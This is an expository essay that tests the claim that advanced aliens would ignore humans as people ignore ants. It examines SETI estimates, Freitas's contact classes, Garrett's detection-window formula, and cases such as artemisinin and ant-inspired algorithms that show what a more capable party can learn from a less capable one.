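# Would a more capable civilisation have anything to learn from a less capable one? What the comparison with humans and animals shows

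## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Some writers on extraterrestrial life hold that a civilisation far more capable than ours would have nothing to gain from us, and would treat us roughly as people treat ants. They mostly use the idea to explain why astronomers have found no signals from other stars, despite listening since 1960. The physicist Enrico Fermi argued that a society able to travel between stars should have had time to spread through the Galaxy long ago. Perhaps no such society exists, or perhaps one knows about us and sees no point in contacting us. More recently, people who worry about artificial intelligence have made the same comparison, with machines in place of the extraterrestrials.

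The physicist Michio Kaku put the claim plainly in an interview with the Observer (2015) about a star whose strange dimming had started talk of alien engineering. He thinks it obvious that a person who comes across an anthill on a country road would not offer the ants trinkets and nuclear energy, or ask to meet their queen. He thinks the same holds for any visitors who could land on the White House lawn. In his words, "we have nothing to offer them", and they stay away because "we're just not that interesting." In another version, which circulates widely under Kaku's name, workers build a ten-lane highway beside the anthill. This version instead makes the point that the ants could not understand the highway or the people building it.

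The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson uses worms for the comparison. In *A brief added SETI thought or two*, the novelist David Brin (2014) quotes and attacks a passage in which Tyson remarks that nobody walks past a worm and wonders what it is thinking, and suggests that a "super species" might walk past us in the same way. On television in May 2014, according to Raw Story's *Neil DeGrasse Tyson's 'great fear'* (2014), Tyson did not mention worms but said that aliens may already have come, seen no sign of intelligent life on Earth, and decided against making contact.

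In a 1985 interview with Studs Terkel, which Laughing Squid reprints in part, the astronomer Carl Sagan gave a reason to expect such a wide gap. Humans had only had radio telescopes for a few decades, and a less capable civilisation could not send a message. Any message must therefore come from a civilisation ahead of us, perhaps by as much as we are ahead of ants or worms. That the sender would be ahead of us is a decent deduction. The size of the lead is more speculative, though the ages of other planets make a large one easy to believe. Vidal (2013), in *The Beginning and the End*, cites an estimate that Earth-like planets around other stars are on average 1.8 billion years older than the Earth, give or take 0.9 billion.

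### Ahead in power, ahead in intelligence

In this report, one civilisation is more capable than another if it can do almost everything the other can, and much that the other cannot. The more capable one may consist of living things or machines. The word "almost" is necessary because abilities cannot all be ranked on a single scale. Vidal compares a shark with a bird, noting that each does well in its own surroundings and that it is hard to argue that either is superior. Two civilisations that developed in very different places might be hard to rank for the same reason.

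Even where the ranking is clear, a civilisation can be ahead in power, in intelligence, or in both. In *Xenology* (1979), a long survey of what alien life might be like, Robert Freitas separated the two by labelling every possible meeting with a pair of numbers.

The first number compares the energy that the two societies command. Freitas supposed four classes of mature civilisation: planetary ones running on about 10^15 watts, stellar ones on 10^26, galactic ones on 10^37 and universal ones on 10^47. A step from planetary to stellar is therefore a factor of 10^11. (Freitas counts humanity as planetary. Kaku, using a similar scale, puts us one level lower, at type zero.) The second number compares minds on the Sentience Quotient, a scale that Freitas first published in *Xenopsychology* (1984). It measures roughly how much information a brain processes for its mass. Freitas put reactive creatures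 at 0, conscious ones at 10 and "communal" minds at 20, and each of those steps is a factor of ten billion.

An "11/0" contact, then, is a meeting between minds of the same grade where one side has a hundred billion times the power. Freitas pictures New York harbour rising out of the sea in front of a man in a canoe. The man may take the newcomers for gods, but they could learn each other's language. Freitas's practical advice for this kind of meeting comes partly from a field manual for ethnographers, with its rules for choosing good informants, such as old people, articulate people and experts on their own traditions. Those rules would be pointless if the informants knew nothing worth recording.

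An "11/10" contact differs in both respects, and across such a gap a message may not be recognised as one. Freitas's example is a single man and a single ant. The film director Stanley Kubrick had said that if an ant traced a message in the sand asking to talk, he would hardly rush to crush it. Freitas replied that an ant could not write. It might at best bite Kubrick on the leg in the rhythm of the digits of pi, three bites, one bite, four bites, and Kubrick would swat it.

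Nobody has ever met a communal mind, and Freitas guessed at the spacing of the scale, but the labels are still useful because popular versions of the claim slide from a lead in technology to a lead in intelligence. Kaku moves in a single sentence from aliens who can land on the White House lawn to aliens for whom we are ants. Tyson (2026), in *Take Me to Your Leader*, reasons that visitors who had reached Earth would be "more advanced than we are, in every way." Their arrival would be evidence of better technology, but not of better minds. The people who crossed the Atlantic in 1492 had the same sort of brain as the people who went to the Moon in 1969, who could draw on five more centuries of accumulated knowledge. Interstellar travel on its own supports an 11/0 contact. An 11/10 contact requires the further assumption that civilisations which last long enough also improve their minds or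 build better ones. That may well be true, especially of a civilisation a billion years old.

### Learning from someone and learning about them

Learning *from* another party means acquiring something it knows, such as a theorem, a technique or an argument. Learning *about* it means gaining facts by studying it, including facts it may not know itself. A doctor learns from a patient where it hurts, and learns about the patient by running a blood test. No ant knows how its colony finds the shortest way to food, but entomologists have worked out a good deal of it.

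The difference matters because only some learning involves contact, meaning interaction that the less capable party notices. Testing an animal's blood usually involves contact, while filming it with a camera hidden in a hedge does not.

Brin's answer to Tyson depends on the difference between talking to a creature and studying it. Brin points out that some people are experts on the brain activity of worms. The average worm will never meet one of them, but there are millions of worms for every person. New technological species appear in the Galaxy perhaps once a year at the very most, so each one would be worth some effort to study. These points give a reason to look at a worm, though not to converse with it, so "they would not care about us" does not follow from "they would not talk to us".

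### How an argument from analogy works

Kaku and Tyson both argue from analogy. Such an argument uses a known case, the source, to judge an unknown one, the target. Here the source is people and ants (or worms), and the target is an advanced civilisation and us. In both cases, one party is far more capable than the other. People take no notice of ants or worms, so Kaku and Tyson conclude that an advanced civilisation will take no notice of us.

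An analogy supports a conclusion only if the shared feature is relevant to it. Suppose two cars have the same colour and the same type of engine, and one of them starts badly in the cold. The shared engine type is a reason to expect the other car to start badly too, but the shared colour is not, even if it matches exactly.

Any of four reasons would explain why people walk past anthills: ants cannot converse, anthills are extremely common, the walker is on the way to somewhere else, and specialists have already found out most of what the walker would ever want to know about ants. Only the first is about a difference in ability, and the ability is language, which humans have. If people ignore anthills mainly because they are common, the comparison suggests that a more capable civilisation would ignore us only if civilisations like ours are common too, and nobody knows whether they are.

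The comparison is also suspiciously easy to change. Sagan spoke of ants and worms to Terkel, but he also put a civilisation millions of years old as far beyond us as we are beyond "a bush baby or a macaque," in a remark Kaku quotes in *The Physics of Extraterrestrial Civilizations*. People treat macaques quite differently from ants. Stephen Hawking, warning against advertising our existence, used the example of Columbus and the Americas, where, The Space Review reports, native populations fell by up to 90 percent. The same article says that Kathryn Denning has criticised this and other historical analogies as poor models for a first contact with aliens, and they probably are. Still, the Columbus case has the feature the ant argument relies on, because one side was far ahead, at least in ships and weapons. That side wanted a great deal from the other, starting with land and gold, so being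 ahead cannot by itself be what makes people lose interest.

### The argument, premise by premise

Without the insects, the claim comes down to three premises:

1. The more capable party already knows, or can cheaply find out, whatever the less capable party knows.
2. It can satisfy its other wants more cheaply at home.
3. It pays only for contact that brings it a net gain.

These claims are supposed to imply that a more capable civilisation will not bother with us. In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1985), the astronomer John Ball summarised the argument while listing possible reasons why we have not heard from other civilisations: "We pose no threat, and we have nothing they want." Ball thought this answer was likely, and very unpopular because people like to feel important. But Ball favoured the zoo hypothesis, which holds that advanced civilisations know of us and deliberately leave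 us alone.

The "no threat" half of that line is worth keeping because safety is also something a civilisation wants, and one with a dangerous neighbour cannot get it just by staying at home. Premise 2 therefore holds only if the neighbour is harmless, which the popular versions assume without argument.

Let k be what contact would add to the advanced party's knowledge beyond what it could find out anyway, w what contact would do to satisfy its other wants beyond what it could get at home, and c the energy, attention and risk that contact would involve. Under premise 3, the advanced party makes contact only if k + w > c. Premises 1 and 2 are meant to show that k and w are small.

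For the claim to hold, the gain from contact has to be very small, because c shrinks as well. Kaku assumes that contact requires a journey of thousands of light years, which would be a lot of effort to visit the equivalent of an anthill, but a radio message would take far less. By Freitas's figures, a stellar civilisation with 10^26 watts could run a transmitter on 10^15 watts, the entire power budget of a planetary civilisation, using one part in a hundred billion of its own power. That is a smaller share than a person uses to bend down and look at an ant. Whoever defends the claim has to argue that the gain from contact is smaller still, or that the main burden is something other than energy. Risk and attention are the obvious candidates, but neither is easy to estimate.

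Premise 3 has little meaning until "gain" is defined. Here, a gain is measured by the advanced civilisation's own goals. If those goals include teaching, helping or having somebody new to talk to, then contact with us is itself what it wants, and nothing it could arrange at home would fully replace it. Premise 3 still holds, but premise 2 must now include the claim that advanced civilisations have no such wants or can satisfy them among themselves.

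### No conversation, no interest, no restraint

Writers who use the ant comparison tend to draw three conclusions from it without separating them: the advanced civilisation will not talk to us, will take no interest in us, and will feel free to crush us. Kaku's anthill answer contains all three. He says that nobody greets the ants, asks whether people don't have "this strange urge to step on a few of them", and says that we're boring.

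The premises do support the conclusion that there will be no conversation. If the advanced party has nothing to gain by talking, and only does what benefits it, it will not talk.

Premise 1 is too weak to show that an advanced civilisation would have no interest in us. It covers only what we know, and so leaves out what could be learned about us. A civilisation might have every theorem humans have ever proved and still not know how our kind of biochemistry turned out, or what our species did with its first nuclear weapons. The phrase "can cheaply find out" is a further problem, because finding out is itself a way of taking an interest. A civilisation that knows everything we know because it records all our broadcasts satisfies premise 1. For "no interest" to follow, the premise would have to cover all worthwhile facts about us, and the advanced civilisation would have to possess them already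 or be able to work them out without observing us.

The third conclusion does not follow. Having nothing to gain by talking to a neighbour is not a reason to burn down his house. The premises concern only the gains from contact, not the gains from destruction. The conclusion needs two more premises. The first is that destroying us would serve some purpose of the advanced party, or would be a side effect of something else it was doing. The second is that it gives our welfare too little weight to hold back. The highway version of Kaku's story suggests the side effect, since people who build ten-lane roads do bury anthills. But applying the story to us requires assuming that we would be in the way of what the advanced party was doing, and that assumption needs its own defence.

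Ball handled this more carefully than most. Ball reasoned that if somebody out there can "squash us like a bug" and has not done so, either we are worth more to them alive or we are at least not much of a nuisance. Even comparisons with insects do not always imply destruction. Freitas quotes the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who pointed out that people leave bees and wasps alone unless they have good reason to interfere. If anything, a civilisation that found us boring would have a reason to leave us alone.

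### Sagan's communication horizon

Sagan turned the first of these conclusions into an estimate. In *On the Detectivity of Advanced Galactic Civilizations* (1973), he argued that civilisations substantially ahead of us will have technologies, and even know laws of nature, that are still beyond us, and "will probably have minimal interest in communicating with us." The communication horizon is the lead at which this begins. Using rough published estimates, he calculated that if the horizon lies about 1,000 years ahead of us, only about one technical civilisation in 10,000 is within our reach, and the nearest of those is some 10,000 light years away.

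The calculation assumes a lifetime for civilisations, which we can work out. Suppose civilisations arise at a steady rate and each lasts L years. Their ages at any moment are then spread evenly between zero and L. We have only just started, so our age is near zero, and the share of civilisations less than 1,000 years ahead of us is 1,000/L. For this share to be one in 10,000, L has to be ten million years. The share would be one in 1,000 if L were one million years, and one in ten if L were 10,000 years.

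Oddly, none of this changes the distance. The number of civilisations within the horizon is the number born in the last thousand years, and that depends on the birth rate and not on how long they go on to live. Sagan had earlier put the total in the Galaxy at about a million. A million civilisations that each last ten million years means one birth every ten years, and so about a hundred births in a thousand years. Spread a hundred civilisations over a disc 100,000 light years across and each gets a patch roughly 9,000 light years on a side, which is close enough to Sagan's 10,000. (A question and its answer would then take 20,000 years between them, so both parties would be far past the horizon before the exchange was over.)

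The figure of 1,000 years is the weak part of Sagan's calculation. He introduced it with an "if", so the rest of the calculation is conditional too. It assumes that a thousand years of history always opens up a comparable gap. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) points out that the logic and the mathematics both change if civilisations survive by ceasing to grow, since one that levelled off early might still be close enough to us to communicate after a very long time. By contrast, *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI* treats the idea of communicating with civilisations billions of years older than ours as preposterous. It proposes adding a factor to the Drake equation, the standard product of factors for estimating how many civilisations we might hear from, to reduce the estimate by excluding those too old to talk to us.

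Sagan also allowed that a very small fraction of very advanced societies might choose to announce themselves to beginners, using "antique communication modes". He suggested pointing smaller radio telescopes at the nearer galaxies in the hope of catching one. This is a considerable concession, because the horizon describes only what most advanced civilisations will probably do, and a search succeeds if it finds one that does otherwise.

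### Garrett's detection window

Sagan used a round number, a thousand years, for how long a civilisation stays visible to instruments like ours. The astrophysicist Michael Garrett replaced it with a formula in *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) and gave a shorter version with the same result in *SETI's blind spot* (2026).

Let K stand for a civilisation's level of technology, and suppose it grows exponentially, K(t) = K₀e^(αt), where α is the growth rate. Below some level Kmin its signals are too weak for us to pick up. Above some level Kmax it uses methods that our instruments cannot register. It reaches the lower level at time ln(Kmin/K₀)/α and the upper one at ln(Kmax/K₀)/α. Subtract the first from the second, and the starting level K₀ drops out:

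detection window = ln(Kmax/Kmin)/α

Garrett assumes that Kmax is a million times Kmin, as a fair guess at how far a technology improves before something else replaces it. That is about twenty doublings, so the window lasts about twenty times as long as the civilisation takes to double its technology.

| Pace of growth | Doubling time | α (per year) | Detection window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, pre-industrial | 100 years | 0.007 | about 2,000 years |
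| Moderate, late 20th century | 25 years | 0.03 | about 500 years |
| Rapid, early AI era | 5 years | 0.14 | about 100 years |
| Driven by superintelligent machines | under 1 year | over 1 | under 20 years |

The length of the window depends much more on the growth rate than on the millionfold range. Raising the range to 10^15 increases the twenty doublings to fifty, which makes every window only two and a half times as long. With optimistic values for the other terms of the Drake equation, Garrett finds that the number of civilisations we could detect is about a hundredth of the window in years, so a window of 100 to 200 years gives one or two. By the same rule, a 2,000-year window gives twenty and a twenty-year window gives a fifth of one. Surveys will also tend to find slow-growing civilisations, because those stay visible for longer.

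Earth is the only case we can check. Between about 1930 and 1990, its radio output came mostly from a few powerful broadcast transmitters, the kind of source that searches have always looked for. Since then, huge numbers of weak, broadband digital devices have taken over, and our searches are already poorly suited to detecting a civilisation like ours. This gives the model some support, but it is only one change of equipment on one planet. The model also simplifies heavily by treating a civilisation's whole technology as a single number that doubles at regular intervals. Garrett grants that growth may level off, by choice or because of physical limits, and that old infrastructure may linger.

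None of this shows whether another civilisation would find us interesting. The formula has no term for what a civilisation wants, and Kmax describes the limits of our telescopes. The formula concerns whether we can detect them, while the ant argument concerns whether they would care about us once they had seen us. Ball thought the Sun, the Earth and mankind so conspicuous that any advanced civilisation must know about us, and such a civilisation could be watching us closely while well beyond our detection limit. But a civilisation with no interest in us might build structures around its star whose waste heat we could detect for a million years. If a civilisation wants beginners to find it, the window for detecting it can stay open however fast its technology grows, and Garrett lists long-lived beacons and powerful transmitters deliberately kept running among the things that would lengthen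 that window.

Sagan's horizon covered both inaccessible technology and lack of interest, and Garrett (2025) mentions both when describing it. Retellings tend to omit one. Universe Today's *Alien Civilizations May Only Be Detectable For A Cosmic Blink* presents the horizon only as the point at which alien technology becomes too sophisticated for us to detect. The omission matters when people cite the silence as evidence that we are boring. If Garrett is right, we should expect silence even from civilisations that find us fascinating, unless they make a special effort to be heard. The silence therefore does little to support Kaku and Tyson's claim, which has to rest on its premises.

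The first premise to test is the one about knowledge, because the argument has a serious problem if a less capable civilisation could know something that a more capable one does not. The more capable civilisation might still get that knowledge by watching, so it also matters whether getting it requires contact. Premise 2, which concerns trade in anything besides knowledge, comes next. The comparison with animals follows, because by then it will be clearer which features of ants and worms would have to apply to us. It is worth asking only after that how an advanced civilisation might treat us, from leaving us alone to eating us. The last test is of the opposite argument, the hope some people have that a more capable AI would keep humans because it found them interesting. That hope needs a reason to think interest would lead to good treatment, just as the ant argument needs a reason to think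 boredom would lead to harm.

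## What a less capable civilisation could know that a more capable one does not

Premise 1 says that the more capable party already knows whatever the other knows, or can find it out with little effort. This is most plausible for arithmetic, since a civilisation a million years old would almost certainly know that 7 is a prime number. It is much less plausible for the history of Portugal. Most human knowledge lies between these two examples, so the premise has to be tested on one kind of knowledge at a time.

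### Mathematics and physics

The best case for expecting overlap comes from Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that we could converse with aliens, if they were willing, because they would think in ways similar to ours. His argument from economics was that every mind has limited space, time and materials, so it needs symbols for objects, causes and goals to manage these resources. His argument from "sparseness" was that everything similar to certain simple ideas is vastly more complicated, so anyone who searches for something like them will find exactly the same ideas.

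Minsky had come across sparseness in an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They set out to run every possible Turing machine (a very simple abstract computer defined by a list of rules), beginning with the shortest lists. Among the first few thousand, some machines just stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Arithmetic also resists small changes. If 139 and 145 were the same number, 6 would have to be zero and 4 plus 5 would have to make 3.

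If Minsky is right, a more capable civilisation already has our arithmetic, and premise 1 holds for simple mathematics. But he conceded that sparseness must fail somewhere, since complicated things can vary in all kinds of ways, and that his arguments might hold only for the early stages of mental evolution. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of rules, so every searcher finds the few small ones but none can look through all the large ones. Suppose the number of possible ideas doubles with each extra symbol needed to write one down. A stellar civilisation in Freitas's sense, with a hundred billion times our power, could use all of it on a blind search and get only about 37 symbols further than we could. Nobody does mathematics by blind search, and better minds would presumably search better. Still, two civilisations could share all of school mathematics and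 know quite different research mathematics.

The advanced civilisation might never have thought of some of the questions our mathematicians have asked, though it might well prove any of our theorems within minutes. For about fifty years, mathematicians wondered whether a single shape could cover the plane only in patterns that never repeat. In 2022 David Smith, a retired print technician in Yorkshire who enjoyed playing with shapes, found one with thirteen sides. He needed help from professional mathematicians, who knew far more mathematics than he did, to prove that it worked. A computer could have listed every shape of that size and type very quickly, but nobody else had noticed this one.

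The philosopher Nicholas Rescher expected civilisations to differ mainly in the questions they ask. He argued in *Extraterrestrial Science* (1985) that science depends on the inquirer's body, surroundings and culture as well as on nature. In one of his examples, a society of porpoises might know a great deal about how water flows and nothing about crystals. Freitas gives a similar example set on Mercury. At one longitude, an enormous Sun rises slowly, stops and sets, then rises again and shrinks as it speeds up towards the zenith. Astronomers at another longitude would see the Sun move differently, and would develop a very different cosmology to explain the same star.

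These examples apply to civilisations at an early stage of development. Mercury's astronomers only need to travel to learn what they cannot learn at home. A civilisation that can travel between stars has presumably encountered crystals and built instruments to detect whatever its members cannot sense. Only the part of Rescher's argument about interests remains. A civilisation able to study anything may still pass over a subject that another finds absorbing, but it may then have no interest in the other's results either.

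Swartz (2001), in *Beyond Experience*, compared mathematics and physics to music, and thought another species about as likely to produce a Newton as a Beethoven. One of his reasons was that people took about two thousand years after Euclid to invent a different geometry. That is weak evidence about a civilisation a billion years old, which would have had time to make such discoveries even after many delays of that length. Swartz is more persuasive about the form that theories take. Physics students learn that mass is a basic quantity, like length and time, but nineteenth-century physicists also had systems that derived the unit of mass from length, using the density of water, or from length and time, using gravitational attraction. Aliens might calculate the path of a cannonball without our concept of mass.

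*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) similarly suggests that alien science could agree with ours about every observation and still look nothing like it, because each had settled into a different local minimum, a body of theory that no small change would improve even though a very different one might be better. The paper supposes that the aliens' theories might be better than ours. Even then, the aliens might find ours useful. In the 1920s physicists developed two versions of quantum mechanics, one using matrices and one using waves, and Swartz imagines two planets with one version each. On Earth, physicists found that the two were equivalent and kept both because some calculations are much easier in one than in the other.

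How much one civilisation can learn from another therefore depends on how far their ways of thinking overlap. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick distinguished complete overlap, partial overlap and none. With no overlap, dialogue may be impossible. Partial overlap is the best case for learning, since there is something new to explain and some common ground for explaining it. Complete overlap could still help a civilisation check what it knows because, as Dick suggested, whatever many independently evolved minds agree on has a better claim to be objective knowledge than what any one of them believes by itself. The physicist Daniel Whiteson, in *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, makes the converse point that if alien physics is different, our own theories are less objective than we often believe. An advanced civilisation has the same problem. It could build machines that think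 differently to check its physics, but it would design them using its own ideas.

### Facts that no theory yields

A complete theory of physics would not include the Portuguese word for an anthill or a list of the animals that evolved on Earth. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and living things on Earth mostly use twenty kinds, so there are 20^100, or about 10^130, possible chains of a hundred amino acids. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A civilisation with a perfect understanding of chemistry could predict how any one of those chains would behave, but it would have to look to find out which of them exist on Earth.

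Even with a bigger computer, the civilisation could not calculate our history without knowing the starting conditions in extraordinary detail, because small differences grow. Without that detail, it could simulate any number of possible Earths and not know which was the real one. The same applies to wars, languages and string quartets. For facts like these, "already knows" is false, so premise 1 is true only if the civilisation "can cheaply find out".

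An advanced civilisation might not want such facts. Swartz suspects that our greatest art would move aliens about as much as Schubert moves a cat. But they might still want to study it, just as people study birdsong without being attracted to it as a blackbird is.

An old civilisation might see its own past in us. In a 2015 essay for the website Centauri Dreams, J. N. Nielsen imagined that the Cuban missile crisis had ended in nuclear war, and that an alien investigator arrived once the radioactivity had faded. The investigator infers from craters where transport routes meet that cities stood there, and from two dead probes orbiting the Sun that the inhabitants had started to explore other planets. Nielsen then imagined an observer arriving at the Earth of 2015, which had sent spacecraft beyond the planets but whose people still could not act together on a planetary scale. Our ten thousand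 years of civilisation would be one per cent of the history of a million-year-old observer. One per cent of our own history is a century, and some of our scientific records cover more than that.

Nielsen thinks such an observer would feel neither fear nor contempt, because it would recognise its own earlier struggles. But it could recognise them without learning anything new, and if it had good archives, it would know its past better from them than from us. Nielsen also assumes that young civilisations develop along broadly similar lines, which Rescher would have doubted. Even a perfect archive, though, covers only one civilisation's history. If that civilisation came close to destroying itself and survived, its historians may never agree on how lucky it was, and to find out they would have to see what happened to others.

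### What one more case is worth

Suppose an observer wants to know what share of civilisations make music. Before it has any cases, it treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If it then sees n civilisations, and s of them make music, its estimate of the share is

m = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

and the variance, a standard measure of how uncertain it still is, is m(1 − m)/(n + 3).

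Suppose the observer now studies one more civilisation. Its new estimate will be (s + 2)/(n + 3) if this civilisation makes music, which has probability m, and (s + 1)/(n + 3) if it does not. These estimates differ by 1/(n + 3), so the variance of the new estimate, as seen beforehand, is m(1 − m)/(n + 3)². The observer expects to remove this much uncertainty, which is 1/(n + 3) of the variance it started with.

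| Civilisations already studied, including itself | Expected cut in variance from one more |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 7.7% |
| 100 | about 1% |
| 100,000 | about 0.001% |

An observer that makes music and knows only itself estimates that two in three civilisations make music, with a variance of 1/18. Studying us would raise the estimate to three in four, since we make music too. If we didn't, the estimate would fall to one in two. Averaged over both possible findings, studying us lowers the variance by a quarter, to 1/24. An observer that already knows a hundred civilisations, half of which make music, starts with much less variance, and studying us would remove nearly 600 times less of it, in absolute terms, than for the first observer.

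How much a more capable civilisation could learn from us depends on how many others it has studied, which we do not know. If a civilisation arises somewhere in the Galaxy every ten years, as Sagan's figures imply, one that had kept watch for a million years could have studied 100,000 others. It would have almost as little to learn from us as we have from one more anthill. But if civilisations are so rare that we are the first an observer has found, we would be among the most informative things it had ever seen.

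The observer's own case does not help with some questions, such as what share of civilisations survive their first few centuries of advanced technology. Any observer millions of years old has survived them, whether the share is large or tiny, so it learns nothing about the share from its own survival. Its sample size is effectively zero, and learning the fate of one young civilisation would cut the expected variance of its estimate by a third. The SETI astronomer Jill Tarter suggests that an old civilisation may have a field of study devoted to the bottlenecks that civilisations face and the ways through them. Its researchers could not learn much by interviewing other survivors, so they would need to observe young civilisations, including some that were about to fail.

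Knowing the share more precisely is useful to the observer only if it might change what the observer does. The survival rate would be useful to an observer deciding whether to prepare for rivals. It is harder to think of a decision that would depend on how many civilisations make music, although many human scholars would want to know anyway.

The formula also treats each civilisation as an independent case of the same thing. If a hundred civilisations all took up music after hearing the same broadcast, they would count as something closer to one case. The astronomers Thomas Kuiper and Mark Morris worried that contact would destroy knowledge in much this way. When civilisations vary, a new one can still add knowledge. Entomologists have named about a million species of insect and still describe thousands more each year, because a new species often raises questions that the known ones cannot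 answer. Similarly, the hundred-and-first civilisation may add almost nothing to the figure for music but be the first anyone has seen with our particular biochemistry.

### Ideas that neither side had

Premise 1 leaves out ideas that neither party has until they meet. Freitas made these central to an ethics of contact he called thermoethics, in which creating information is good and losing it is harmful. He argued that each species develops its own paradigm, a way of interpreting its surroundings and analysing data. When two cultures exchange information, each interprets it through its own paradigm, which produces new data. When one culture imposes its ideas on the other, its own paradigm is merely copied and the other's may disappear. On this view, advanced colonists who take over a planet to civilise its inhabitants waste energy copying what they already have.

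The half of the argument about imposition is easier to accept. When the last speaker of a language dies, whatever people could have learned from that speaker is lost, and the conquerors have gained only more people who speak like them. The half about exchange is incomplete, because Freitas explains why the results would be new but not why they would be valuable. Shuffling the words in a dictionary also creates new data. An advanced civilisation would gain from talking to us only if the conversation produced ideas that it values and could not get as easily from an argument among its own members. If it leads us only in technology, that seems quite likely. If it also has far better minds, it might be able to predict our side of the conversation, although it would have to study us closely first.

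### What people have learned from animals and from one another

People have often been the more capable party, so human experience offers a rough test of premise 1. In 1992 the endocrinologist John Eng and his colleagues reported finding a molecule they named exendin-4 in the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard of Mexico and the south-western United States. It resembles GLP-1, a human gut hormone that makes the pancreas release insulin when blood sugar is high. Natural GLP-1 makes a poor drug because enzymes break it down within minutes, but exendin-4 lasts for hours. American regulators approved a synthetic version, exenatide, for diabetes in 2005.

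Exendin-4 is one of about 5 × 10^50 possible chains of 39 amino acids, so chemists would never have found it by trying chains at random. But they did not strictly need it. Researchers already knew about human GLP-1, and Novo Nordisk made a longer-lasting version by attaching a fatty acid to a slightly altered copy. That drug, liraglutide, won American approval in 2010. Studying the lizard therefore gave medicine a head start of about five years, or more if the success of exenatide encouraged work on the other drugs.

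Computer scientists got a useful extra tool from watching ants, though they could have managed without it. Around 1990, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues in Brussels gave Argentine ants a choice of two bridges to their food, one longer than the other. At first the ants chose at random. Those on the short bridge got back sooner, so scent built up faster there and attracted more ants, until nearly all of them were using it. Marco Dorigo, then a doctoral student in Milan, developed this into a method called ant colony optimisation. A program sends simulated ants on tours of a set of cities, strengthens the simulated scent along the shorter tours, lets all the scent gradually fade, and repeats. Programmers have used it to plan delivery routes and direct traffic through networks. But they already had good methods for many of these problems, including one for finding short tours that Shen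 Lin and Brian Kernighan published in 1973, and the best ant programs often add conventional steps that improve each tour directly.

In a 2012 study, the Stanford researchers Balaji Prabhakar, Katherine Dektar and Deborah Gordon examined how a colony of harvester ants regulates the number of ants it sends out for seeds. Foragers lose water in the desert heat, so a fruitless search wastes water. The researchers found that ants leave the nest faster when others return quickly with food, and more slowly when few come back. TCP, the set of rules that governs much of the traffic on the internet, works in a similar way: a computer sends data faster or slower depending on how promptly acknowledgements return. Engineers designed TCP in the 1970s and improved its handling of congestion in the late 1980s without drawing on the ants' method. Someone who understood that method in 1970 might have saved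 them some work. The resemblance slightly supports Minsky, since evolution and a group of engineers arrived at much the same simple solution.

The animals in these cases did not know what people learned by studying them. Whether we would be in the same position relative to a more capable civilisation depends partly on whether humans differ from animals in kind. Humans can at least write down what they have noticed, and the discovery of artemisinin shows that this can help readers who know far more science than the writer did.

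By the 1960s, malaria parasites in South-East Asia had become resistant to chloroquine, the standard drug. China started a secret research programme in 1967, and two years later the pharmacologist Tu Youyou began leading a group for it in Beijing. The group collected some 2,000 traditional recipes and tested about 380 herbal extracts on infected mice. Sweet wormwood looked promising at first, but the group could not reproduce the results. Tu went back to the old texts and found an instruction in Ge Hong's fourth-century handbook of emergency remedies to soak the herb in water, wring out the juice and drink it, with no mention of boiling. She suspected that heat had been destroying the active ingredient, and switched to ether, which boils at about 35°C. In October 1971 the new extract cleared the parasites from every mouse in the test. Her group isolated the active ingredient, artemisinin,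 the following year, and Tu shared the Nobel Prize in 2015.

Scientists might have found artemisinin some other way, but the US Army had screened more than 200,000 compounds for activity against malaria and missed it. The drug depends on an unusual bridge of two oxygen atoms, which few chemists would have thought to include. Somebody testing enough plants with enough solvents would probably have found it eventually. Ge Hong knew nothing about parasites, and most of the old recipes that Tu's group tried led nowhere. But he knew which plant to use and how to prepare it, and that saved people with much better science a long search. Tu's group, though, belonged to the same species as Ge Hong and wanted to cure the same fevers. Visitors from another star would be unlikely to catch malaria, so they would need some other reason to study our medicine.

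## Whether getting that knowledge calls for contact

If visitors had a reason to study our medicine, they would not have to contact us to do it. They could watch us from a distance, or take a sample or a copy.

A more capable civilisation could learn a lot about us by watching from a distance. Sunlight reflected from the Earth shows that the air contains oxygen, and our broadcasts carry news, music and some science. The physicist Michael Lampton argued in *Information-driven societies and Fermi's paradox* (2013) that an advanced civilisation interested mainly in information could get it by remote sensing, without travelling. That is plausible for atmospheric chemistry, but much less so for the contents of a notebook. A visible-light telescope would have to be about three times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun to make out an object one metre across from 100 light years away.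 It would also need mirrors with roughly ten times the area of the Earth's surface to catch one photon a second from it.

A small probe nearby would do better than a telescope. William Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, expects advanced civilisations to hide such probes near inhabited planets, where they could tap communications and pick up physical samples. No telescope would have found exendin-4 in the Gila monster's venom, but a probe could scoop up soil or seawater containing the DNA of thousands of species without anyone noticing. Lane supposes that the probe would reduce everything of value to information and transmit that, so it would not have to carry the sample home.

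This leaves some things that only contact could provide. An observer could read everything Ge Hong wrote without finding out why he soaked the wormwood in water, if he never wrote that down. Somebody would have to ask him. Contact is also the only way to have the kind of conversation that gives both sides new ideas, or to see how we react to meeting someone else. (A civilisation able to copy a person's brain could question the copy without the original noticing, though the copy would certainly call that contact.)

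### The contact rule

The earlier condition for contact, k + w > c, compared the gains from contact with its costs. If the advanced civilisation wants only knowledge, w is zero and the condition becomes k > c. But contact can also destroy knowledge by changing what the observer wanted to study. Such a civilisation should therefore make contact only if the knowledge contact adds exceeds its extra cost plus the knowledge it destroys.

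As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 units of knowledge to gain about a young civilisation, including how it will develop if left alone. Watching it reveals 80 of them and takes 5 units of effort. Contact could reveal all 100 for the same effort, but it ends the civilisation's independent development, so whatever that future would have held is lost.

| Method | Within reach | Cost | Destroyed | Net |
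|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | 80 | 5 | 0 | 75 |
| Contact, with 50 units in the independent future | 100 | 5 | 50 | 45 |
| Contact, with 20 units in that future | 100 | 5 | 20 | 75 |
| Contact, with nothing in that future | 100 | 5 | 0 | 95 |

Contact adds 20 units of knowledge to what watching would provide, so the two methods tie if contact also destroys 20. If it destroys more, even an observer who wants all 100 units of knowledge about us would learn more by only watching.

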